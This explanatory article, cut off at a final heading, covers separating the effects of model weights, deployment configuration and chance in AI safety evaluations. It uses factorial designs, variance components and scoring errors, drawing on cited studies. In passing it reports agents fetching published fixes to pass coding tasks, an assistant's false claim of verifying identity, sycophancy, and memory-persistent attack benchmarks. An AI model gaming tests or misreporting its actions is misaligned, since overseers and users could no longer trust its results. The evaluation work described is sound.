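# How much of an AI model's behavior comes from its weights and how much from its configuration

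## What weights, configuration and chance each contribute to behavior

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, its configuration and chance. The weights are the billions of numbers that training fixes, and they make one model different from another. The configuration is everything people set around the weights at run time: standing instructions, the software that connects the model to the outside world, the tools it can use, and the settings for sampling its output. Because of chance, the same model in the same configuration can answer a question acceptably and, a minute later, answer it badly.

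Published safety scores are usually listed under the model's name alone. Gringras (2026) observes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that the vast majority of safety benchmark results come from models tested alone, with just a prompt and a response, while companies often deploy the same models inside larger software. A bank that reads "90% safe" in a model's documentation therefore has to guess how much of that figure comes from the weights and how much from a test set-up it will never use. Researchers can measure each share by running several models in several configurations and comparing the results.

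### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant on a model it rents from the developer that trained it. A customer writes that she has moved and asks for a new card at her new address. Most deployed systems have the same stages as this example.

The company that deploys a model, called the operator, gives it standing instructions in a system prompt before any user message. A bank's system prompt might tell the assistant to verify a customer's identity before changing an address. The operator controls this text but only partly controls how strongly it affects the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and neither operators nor users can override the hard rules at the top. Anthropic likewise says its Claude models have to weigh instructions from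 Anthropic itself, operators and end users. Developers train models to apply such rankings, so the effect of a system prompt depends partly on the model's weights.

The customer's message then reaches the harness, which some studies call a scaffold. This is the software that feeds a model its context, runs its tool calls and loops until a task ends. The harness combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the earlier conversation and the new message into a single request. It also limits what the model can do. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, describes the harness as a control layer that checks each action the model requests, executes the permitted ones and formats the result for the model's next turn. The paper notes that a model without permission to write files cannot cause the file damage that a model with that permission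 can. The operator may build or buy the harness, and sometimes the developer supplies it with the model.

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the developer's server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each to an integer from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the integers through a long chain of matrix multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The bank's instructions can change the probabilities for this one request, but nothing in the request alters the weights.

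Next the server picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation, so a response of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Most of the chance enters when the server picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and another, top_p, excludes the improbable ones. One unusual pick early in a response changes the input to every later step. Operators used to control these settings routinely, but on several current models they no longer do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells operators to remove temperature and top_p from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, the model rejects any non-default value for these settings. People who run an openly published model on their own machines can still change all of them. Even a temperature of zero, which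 should always select the most probable token, leaves some variation, for example from the way a provider groups requests for processing.

In our case, the model may output a tool call, such as one to look up a customer or change an address. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model.

In a test, the sequence ends with a grader, which the evaluator controls. The grader affects the score but isn't part of the deployed system. It may be a few lines of code, a person, or a language model (then called a judge). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, the assistant might write "I have verified your identity" and then change the address without any verification. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass that run,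 but one that inspects the bank's records would fail it.

In the spring of 2026, changes to the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made its work worse while the model's weights stayed the same. Users complained for weeks about the decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the underlying weights were unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does on a request, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a harness change that was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again on every following turn, and the agent seemed forgetful and repeated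 itself. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses, and one evaluation later showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic also released the April 16 change with Opus 4.7, so anyone who moved to the new model that day received new weights and a new system prompt at once. To isolate the prompt's effect, Anthropic's engineers removed its lines one by one and compared the results for each model.

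### The result as a function

The stages above fit into one expression. For a single run on a single test question or task (an item),

behavior = f(weights, configuration, item, chance)

and the grader then turns the behavior into a score. The expression commits nobody to a simple form for f. In particular, f need not be a sum in which the weights contribute so many points and the system prompt so many more. Every response needs both a model and some configuration to run it in, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of one response the weights produced. The sensible question concerns differences: when scores vary across models and configurations, how much of the variation goes with a change of model, how much with a change of configuration, and how much remains when both stay the same?

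*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits its scores into four parts: model, harness, the interaction of the two, and variation across repeated runs. Variation across runs can be large for any single task. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. An evaluator who saw one failure in three attempts could easily blame a new system prompt for a result that was due to chance.

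### A two-by-two example

The smallest experiment that can separate the effects of weights from those of configuration uses two models and two configurations. Each figure in the invented table below is the percentage of safe responses over so many runs that chance no longer matters.

| | Plain chat | Office agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 80 | 74 | 77 |
| Average | 85 | 67 | 76 |

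Suppose an evaluator has tested only Model A in the office agent, and it scored 60. Model A may be unsafe everywhere and would score 60 in plain chat too. The office agent may lower every model's score to 60. Or the office agent may be harmless to most models, and Model A alone handles it badly. The score is consistent with all three explanations, which call for different remedies (another model, another harness, or another pairing). More runs of the same test would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calls this the attribution problem: a benchmark measures what a model and a harness achieve together, and crediting either one requires a more specific comparison.

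Comparing different models in different configurations is no better, because the gap in scores reflects both differences. If one laboratory reports a score of 90 for Model A in plain chat and another reports 74 for Model B in the office agent, Model A looks safer by 16 points, but a buyer who wants an office agent would do better with Model B.

With all four cells filled, we can calculate main effects. A factor is anything the experiment varies, and a level is one value of it. A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across all levels of the other factors. Here, the model's main effect is 2 points in favor of Model B (77 against 75), and the configuration's is 18 points in favor of plain chat (85 against 67). *MedicalHarness* expresses main effects as distances from the overall average, which for our table are −1 for Model A, +1 for Model B, +9 for plain chat and −9 for the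 office agent.

If only main effects mattered, Model A would score 76 − 1 − 9 = 66 in the office agent, but it scores 60. The 6-point difference is the interaction, the part of a factor's effect that depends on the level of another factor. It is easier to see in the rows, where moving from chat to the agent lowers Model A's score by 30 points and Model B's by only 6. An interaction like this can also make averages misleading. Model B leads by 2 points on average, but Model A leads by 10 in chat and trails by 14 in the agent. This change in the order of two models is called a rank reversal.

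Real interactions can be larger than the invented one. Gringras tested six models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered the same items directly and through a map-reduce harness, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the answers. Under that harness, the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 percentage points and that of Llama 4 rose by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel, so an average over the two models would show a rise of only about one point.

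### Where the boundary is unclear

A system prompt is clearly part of a model's configuration, but several other things that evaluators vary, sometimes unintentionally, are harder to classify as weights or configuration.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights no matter who does it. If the bank fine-tunes its rented model on old customer conversations, the result counts as a different model for measurement, even if the bank thinks of fine-tuning as a setting. Quantization also changes the weights slightly, by storing each one with less precision so that the model is cheaper to run. The company serving the model is often the one that chooses to quantize it, but the model keeps its name.

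Reasoning effort is a run-time setting and so part of the configuration, but the model's response to it comes from the weights. Anthropic explains that the model receives the effort level as another input and learned in training how to behave at each level. According to Anthropic's *Effort* documentation page, a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, so setting two models to "high" may not hold effort constant.

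Defaults cause a similar difficulty. An operator who replaces Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 by editing only the model's name also switches on thinking, which is off by default on the older model and on by default on the newer one. Moving on to Opus 5.5 lowers the default effort from high to medium. Each edit therefore changes both the weights and the configuration, which is a diagonal move in the two-by-two table. If an operator also has Anthropic's servers automatically re-run refused requests on another model, the answers in one test may come from two sets of weights.

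A hosted model's behavior can depend on its provider in ways the evaluator may be unable to see. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from public evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities because they quantize it differently or limit how much text it can take in. Bugs and provider-side changes can also degrade a served model in ways that are hard to detect from total scores. The guide advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones, investigate large gaps, and record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings.

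Based on these cases, a workable convention is to treat any change to the model's weights as a new level of the model factor, and anything sent or set at run time as configuration. Outsiders can't inspect a hosted model's weights, so its label should include the version name, the provider and the dates of testing. Otherwise, a change the provider makes partway through testing will look like an effect of whatever the evaluator was varying at the time.

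### Two questions and who needs the answers

This reference shows how much of the variation in a model's behavior comes from each of weights, configuration and chance, and whether a ranking of models by safety holds when the configuration changes.

How much the configuration changes scores and whether it changes the ranking of models are separate questions. If the office agent in the table had lowered both models' scores by 18 points, the configuration would matter a great deal, but Model A would still lead Model B, 72 to 62. If the two models had started one point apart, a slight difference in how the configuration affected them could have reversed their ranking. The main published results also seem to conflict. Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in safety outcomes to the type of harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which measured success at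 coding tasks, found that the variance in scores (a standard measure of spread) was nearly eight times as large across harnesses as across models, with rank reversals in six of nine comparisons.

Developers need the answers to decide whether to fix a fault in the weights or in the configuration. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its line about response length within days. Operators need to know whether a published score applies to their own product, and whether the safer of two models on a leaderboard will also be safer behind their own system prompt. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists developers, deployers and third-party evaluators as its readers and expects evaluation results to inform procurement. Evaluators must divide a budget between more models, more configurations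 and more repeated runs, and they can use the sizes of the contributions to decide which would teach them most. A regulator who requires a safety test before release must decide what the result covers. If it covers only the weights, an operator can later change the harness without a new test, and whether that is acceptable depends on how strongly the weights and harness interact.

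## Choosing the models and settings to cross

The two-by-two example started with its models and configurations already chosen, but an evaluator has to pick them from dozens of models and an almost unlimited number of prompts, harnesses and settings. The choice affects every resulting figure. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 100 everyday assistant tasks in five harnesses. Across the eleven models that ran in all five, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the choice of harness for 0.36%. Among the five best models, the shares were 65.6% and 16.5%. The harnesses were the same in both calculations, but leaving out the weaker models removed most of the differences between models.

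### What the result should speak for

Before choosing levels, the evaluator should name the configurations the conclusion should cover. A bank that has already built its assistant needs a result about that assistant, so it can test each candidate model with the assistant's existing system prompt, harness and tools. It can ignore other configurations as long as this set-up stays the same, but set-ups usually change. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a comparison of coding harnesses, cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses. The bank would therefore be wise to add a likely revision of its set-up as a second level.

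A public evaluator writes for many operators, so it wants to test configurations in common use, but nobody has a list of all deployed configurations to sample from. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) instead used only prompt templates, sampling settings and numbers of worked examples for which they could cite a source. They tested three small open models on five benchmarks. Their core tier follows benchmark and evaluation-package practice. Their stress tier adds a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.7. Both appear in related research, but neither is a benchmark's fixed default. They recorded the list before seeing any results, so they could not keep adding settings until a ranking changed. A citation shows that somebody uses a setting but not how many people do, and they don't call their list a representative sample.

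A regulator or security team may care more about the worst plausible configuration than about common use. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's memory, skills and files, ran each of its 328 cases with the most permissive settings that each harness supports for unattended use. A high failure rate under those settings is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed when an operator requires approval for every action. To assess common use, an evaluator can average the results across configurations, ideally weighted by how often people use each one. The worst case should be judged by the result from the worst-performing configuration.

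When it isn't clear which settings matter, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that crosses the factors that vary in deployment. In Messing's applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance.

### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the experiment. It is random if those levels are a sample from a larger population and the conclusion is meant to cover the whole population. The score of model m in configuration c is the same sum either way:

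score = μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_m and β_c are the main effects of the model and the configuration, γ_mc is their interaction and ε is chance. If configuration is fixed, the evaluator wants the individual values of β_c, such as the +9 for plain chat and −9 for the office agent in the earlier table. If it is random, the evaluator uses those two values only to estimate how widely β_c varies across all the configurations they might have drawn. This spread, called the variance component, helps predict how far the score might move in an untested harness.

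Researchers classify the same factor as fixed or random depending on the question they are asking. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, since others would have served equally well, but treats models as fixed because people select them on purpose. Messing also treats temperature as fixed, much like a dose. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that collects agent benchmarks, treats model and harness as fixed and the benchmark as random. Gringras treats the same four configurations as fixed in the main regression, which estimates the effect of each harness, and as random in a second analysis, which tests whether a model would keep its position if the harness changed.

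*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. A bank that tests a model on 500 typical customer requests normally wants to know its generalized accuracy, so the margin of error has to allow for the requests the bank happened not to pick.

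Treating a factor as random requires many levels. If an evaluator draws four harnesses at random from a normally distributed population and measures each one perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance component still runs from about a third of the estimate to about 14 times it. With twenty harnesses, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. Real studies use three to seven harnesses, chosen for popularity or convenience, so treating the harness as fixed is usually easier to defend. Li and colleagues treat their configurations as fixed. They can show that some documented configuration reverses a ranking, but they don't estimate how often that happens in practice.

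### Full, fractional and nested designs

A fully crossed design runs every level of each factor with every level of the others. *Harness-Bench* (2026), for instance, ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 tasks. Full crossing lets the evaluator estimate every interaction, but each new factor multiplies the number of runs. Koc and colleagues used 59 model-harness pairs, three levels of reasoning effort, and three attempts at each of 100 tasks, which comes to 53,100 runs.

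A fractional design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. If an evaluator wants to test five switches (a strict system prompt, tool access, memory, a critic that reviews each answer, and high reasoning effort), there are 32 combinations. The evaluator can code each switch as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and keep only the combinations whose five codes multiply to +1. That leaves 16: five with one switch on, ten with three on, and one with all five on. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used this design, with two runs of each combination, to test five changes to the training of small language models.

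Using fewer runs makes some effects ambiguous. Because all five codes multiply to +1 in every run, the product of any two always equals the product of the other three. The evaluator therefore can't distinguish the joint effect of system prompt and tools from a three-way interaction of memory, critic and effort. The design does separate the single-switch and pairwise effects from one another, and it works well if interactions among three or more switches are small. If they aren't, two large effects of opposite sign can cancel, leaving a measured effect near zero.

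Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations gives less information about their effects. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 prompt components, such as role setting and in-context examples, on one model. Every prompt contained exactly three components, which allows 455 prompts, and the study ran 21 of them. Fifteen components form 105 pairs, so 21 runs are enough to identify strong components but not to estimate every pairwise effect. In a safety study, whether a ranking holds depends on the interaction between model and configuration, so information about that interaction is the last thing to give up. A sensible compromise is to test a fraction of the configurations and run every model in each one selected.

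In a nested design, each level of one factor occurs with only one level of another. Some nesting is natural and harmless, such as when each item belongs to one benchmark. Reasoning effort is effectively nested within the model. Koc and colleagues ran most models at low, medium and high effort, but three models offered low, high and maximum instead, and they treat effort levels as comparable only within a model.

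Nesting makes models hard to compare on a leaderboard where each developer uses its own harness, because every comparison changes both the model and the harness. If Model A scores 82 in its developer's harness and Model B scores 76 in another, Model A may be 6 points better. It may equally be 4 points worse, if its harness adds 10 points more than Model B's. As Liu and Han put it, such a leaderboard also ranks the harnesses that submitters chose. Running each model in the other's harness would supply the two missing cells.

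Testing every model in the same harness also removes the confusion, but only for that harness. *HarnessSafe* compares seven harness configurations in one experiment and, in another, keeps Claude Code fixed while varying the model. The second experiment compares the models fairly inside Claude Code, but it can't show whether they would rank the same in other harnesses.

### Items, repeated runs and missing cells

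Every cell should use the same items because items differ greatly in difficulty. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between items within a category account for 72.2% of the variance of the average score. If two configurations answer the same n items, much of this variation cancels out in the comparison:

variance of the difference = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

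The σ terms measure how much scores vary across items in each configuration, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of item scores. With separate sets of items, ρ is zero. Sharing items roughly halves the margin of error if the spreads are equal and the correlation is 0.7. Gringras's data show a similar gain. For ReAct, a harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, the 95% interval for the change in safety runs from −1.7 to +0.2 percentage points if the calculation ignores the pairing, and from −1.2 to −0.2 if it accounts for it.

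Tasks with identical wording can still differ. Liu and Han used coding problems from public repositories, and in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. Agents can also leave behind files or memories that make the next task easier or harder. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, therefore resets the workspace, saved state and simulated services before every case.

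Each cell needs repeated runs because one score per cell gives only the sum γ_mc + ε in the equation above, so the interaction can't be separated from chance. Liu and Han, for example, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses on 445 coding tasks. In the first run, the three pass rates were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Anyone with only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs together the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

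*MedicalHarness* repeats each pairing of model and harness with different random seeds, so it can estimate chance variation from the differences within a pairing. Koc and colleagues also made repeated attempts, but their calculation uses one average per pairing, and they note that their interaction share of 4.0% includes some sampling noise. Many items partly make up for few runs, because chance differences on single items average out. But they don't correct for a problem that affects a whole run, such as a fault at the provider that day.

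Most large grids end up with missing cells. Koc and colleagues left out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes because that harness could not send the model's requests to the right provider without modification. They compared the five harnesses on the eleven models that all of them ran. *HarnessRisk* has a larger gap, with four models run in all three harnesses but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 run only in OpenClaw. A plain average for OpenClaw would include two models that the other harnesses never ran, so the fair comparison uses the four shared models and reports the other two separately.

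The evaluator should never assume a score for a combination that can't be tested. For example, an attack through memory can't succeed in a harness that has no memory feature. *HarnessSafe* neither scores such cases nor treats them as safe. The absence of a risky feature may well be an advantage for an operator choosing a product, but it isn't evidence that the model would resist the attack.

### Harnesses as shipped or minimal ones

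An evaluator can test harnesses as their makers ship them or write minimal ones that differ in only one respect. Operators install shipped harnesses, so the results apply directly to purchasing decisions. But shipped harnesses differ from each other in many ways at once. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that swapping harnesses changes the prompt, tools and runtime together, so their comparison doesn't show which of these causes a difference.

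Even a shipped harness needs an adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and a bad adapter can make the harness look worse than it is. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. In their own study, they pinned the software versions and aligned three settings: the step limit, the point at which the harness condenses a long conversation, and network access. They left the rest as shipped and listed the conditions that still differed.

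*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* holds more constant, with the same task order, execution environment, scoring pipeline, 50-step budget and 120-second limit per step in every cell. This makes it easier to trace a difference to the part of the harness that the researchers varied, but the results are less likely to match those of a commercial product.

The two approaches work well in sequence. An evaluator can compare shipped harnesses first and, if one stands out, vary its parts one at a time. Liu and Han did this when OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on Qwen3.8-27B. They suspected that a limit on response length was cutting off answers, so they raised the limit and reran the affected tasks. Passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 trials. This supports their suspicion, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

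### When prompt variants count as noise

Evaluators often run several wordings of a prompt, average the scores and treat the spread as measurement noise. This is valid only if all the wordings test the same thing. Messing requires variants to share the task or grading rubric, the benchmark content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method.

For the bank's assistant, "verify the customer's identity before changing an address" and "before you change an address, verify who the customer is" are variants in this sense. "Change addresses promptly, and verify identity if in doubt" is a different instruction. If it leads to more unverified changes, that is a finding about the system prompt, and averaging its results with those of the other two would hide that finding.

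Messing also counts different harnesses as prompt variants, because a harness sets the system prompt, the tools and the agent's loop. This fits poorly with the rule, since two harnesses with different tools may present different tasks. Gringras's map-reduce harness also changes the answer format, because it drops the answer options from most of the calls that work on a multiple-choice question. The harness should be a separate factor unless the evaluator has checked that the task and answer format stay constant.

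Other cases call for judgment. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh listed defensible prompts for simulating survey respondents and crossed them with six models. For a question on gun control, framing accounted for about 2.5 times as much variance as any other choice, including the model. Some of that variance could come from real differences in meaning, because a defensible framing may still ask a slightly different question. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with two scoring methods that measure different things, so they recalculated their ranking results separately for each.

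### The design of *Safety Under Scaffolding*

The October 2026 version of Gringras's study puts most of these decisions into practice. It crosses six models from six developers (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2) with four configurations: a direct call to the model, ReAct, map-reduce, and a two-agent harness in which a critic reviews the first answer. All the models answer the same 2,617 items from four benchmarks: 800 on social bias, 817 on common falsehoods, 500 on whether the model refuses the right requests, and 500 on sycophancy. That makes 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 records, one per item in each cell. Without repeats, the study can't separate a lasting effect on a particular item from a chance change in the answer.

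The analysis uses 60,112 of these records and excludes 2,696. The exclusions include all 2,000 Gemini records on sycophancy, because the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The rest are 625 empty responses, 66 GPT-5.2 records with the wrong prompt attached, and 5 responses that the judge could not score. Multiple-choice answers that the software could not read stayed in the data and count as incorrect.

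Gringras preregistered the study, publicly recording his hypotheses, statistical model and scoring rules before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most striking. The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which he later corrected. The uncorrected departures include adding Mistral Large 2 to the five planned models, replacing the planned regression with a simpler one, and a configuration error that limited every configuration to 1,024 output tokens when the harnesses should have had 2,048. The error affected the responses, since 519 of the 625 empty ones had reached the limit. Gringras also discovered that the items he had registered as a sycophancy test asked for facts about AI, so he kept them as a control and added a real sycophancy benchmark through an addendum. The finding that Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions under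 map-reduce comes from this later benchmark.

Gemini has no sycophancy results, which affects any comparison of its overall average with other models' averages. In direct calls, Gemini averages 89.6% safe and Opus 4.6 averages 85.2%, but only Opus's average includes sycophancy, the hardest of the four benchmarks. Without it, Opus averages about 94%, ahead of Gemini. Gringras's breakdown of variance uses a method that works with missing combinations, but his estimate of how reliably an overall score separates models leaves Gemini out entirely. That estimate is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a check that keeps Gemini's other results gives 0.37. Both intervals run from zero to nearly 0.9, so the data are too imprecise to show which estimate is closer.

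The four configurations are simple versions of common patterns and don't represent a particular product or a sample of products. Each harness has its own internal prompts, so even this controlled comparison can't separate the effect of a harness's structure from the effect of its wording. The ReAct harness had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and 3,517 of its 14,441 records with usable logs contain a tool call. Its small average effect is therefore weak evidence about agents that browse the web or edit files.

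Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The main risk is that many small decisions about prompts and answer extraction would favor Opus. One such decision, to read the last answer in a response instead of the first, raised Llama 4's accuracy on the bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0%. Gringras used the same code for every model, automated the scoring and repeated the main analysis without Opus. In that analysis, the average loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two harnesses were no longer statistically significant. Leaving out Opus's scores can't undo decisions made with Opus's help, however, and Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

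## Checking that a difference is in the behavior and not in the scoring

A grid of scores is useful only if every score in it comes from the same test, and some changes of configuration alter the test itself. For example, a harness may give the model only part of a question, or a system prompt may lead to longer answers that the scoring software misreads. The score changes even though the model is no more or less safe, and a calculation that splits the variation into shares will attribute the change to the configuration. More runs won't remove this error, because it recurs in every run.

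### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which software can score easily, whereas deployed assistants answer in their own words. To measure how much this matters, Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in both formats. The questions came from his sycophancy benchmark, TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), BBQ (social bias), MMLU, and the facts about AI that he used as a control. Each model answered every question directly and also through a simple harness, in which three calls each receive the whole question and a fourth combines their answers. This produced 4,400 records (220 questions × 5 models × 2 formats × 2 setups). The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

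| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The harness hardly changed how many safe or correct answers the models gave. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave 772 out of 1,100 both with and without it. On the open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

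The effect of format also depended on the model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 2.9 points higher with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice ones (60.0% vs. 57.1%), while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher (75.0% vs. 42.1%). Of the five models, GPT-5.2 scored best on multiple-choice questions and Opus scored best on open-ended ones. If an evaluator tested plain chat with multiple-choice questions and an agent with open-ended ones, the difference between the models' gains would look like an interaction between model and harness.

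The scoring method changed along with the format, so the results don't establish that models are less sycophantic when they write freely. Software extracted a letter from each multiple-choice answer, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended answers under separate instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge could produce the same gaps. Opus 4.6 audited 30 open-ended BBQ responses and found no lenient verdicts, but it was one of the tested models, and no person checked its work. Having one judge grade the responses in both formats would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring.

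Part of the MMLU gap arises because three of the 50 questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version didn't show. Without those three, the advantage of multiple choice in direct calls shrinks from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The control is too small to be conclusive, with only ten questions and a 95% interval from −16 to +15 points.

### When a harness drops the answer options

Map-reduce, the harness with the largest average loss in Gringras's main study, changes the question format partway through a run. It splits a question into parts and sends each part to a separate call, or worker, which sees only that part. A final call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and picks a letter. The workers are in effect answering an open-ended question, and the final call has to match their answers to options they never saw.

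To confirm this, Gringras logged the text of every call in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the call that splits up the question (some questions had no options to begin with) but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. He then reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the options added to every worker's prompt and a note to consider them. The share of the loss that this recovered is

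recovery = (restored − map-reduce) / (direct − map-reduce)

For example, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers in direct calls, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it regained 29 of the 32 it had lost.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
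| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore explain a good part of the loss for four models and apparently none of it for Llama 4. The percentages are rough, with an interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The added note also changed the workers' instructions as well as their information, so the loss doesn't divide neatly into a format part and a reasoning part.

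The bank's customers don't attach lettered options to their questions, so the part of the map-reduce loss that comes from missing options is little help in predicting how a map-reduce assistant would treat those customers. The same harness could still drop something that matters, such as a detail in a customer's message.

### Misread answers

Even when the model receives the whole question, software still has to find the answer in its response. In Gringras's small comparison of agents built with commercial frameworks, those built with CrewAI seemed to beat those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK by 48 percentage points on the facts about AI. The scoring code searched for a single capital letter. When a response began "I can determine that...", the code recorded the answer as "I" and marked it wrong. Nearly all these errors affected the Agents SDK agents, because their template produced responses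 averaging 765 characters, while the CrewAI template mostly produced a single letter. After Gringras limited the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, which he also attributes to response formatting.

In the same comparison, no model in any framework ever chose "unknown" on BBQ, because the code that loaded the questions had left out the answer options. "Unknown" is the right answer when a passage doesn't contain the information, so agent frameworks seemed to make models strikingly biased.

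A researcher could easily have believed either result, since both had plausible explanations based on how agents behave. Gringras found the "I" error by reading pairs of raw outputs, after repeating his analysis under many different statistical choices had failed to expose it.

Li and colleagues found eight errors when they audited their own code. The most damaging one cut off the end of prompts longer than 2,048 tokens, where the test question was. Prompts with five worked examples were affected most, so any apparent effect of adding examples would have included the effect of deleting the question. They fixed the errors and reran the whole grid.

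Even established evaluation packages can give the same model different scores. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three popular packages with the same nominal settings: 300 questions per benchmark, no worked examples and no random sampling. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which lm-evaluation-harness did not include, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points.

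The packages measure different things under one benchmark name. For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. Inspect labels the answers A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM joins the question and answer into one text before ranking the candidates. The packages also word their prompts differently and sample different questions. Sampling alone can't explain the gaps, since two random draws of 300 questions would rarely differ by more than about 8 points. How much each of the other differences contributes is unknown, because separating them would mean rewriting the tasks inside the packages. Li and colleagues held everything else constant in their own harness and found that switching between reading the model's written answer and comparing probabilities changed Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points.

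### Judges that disagree

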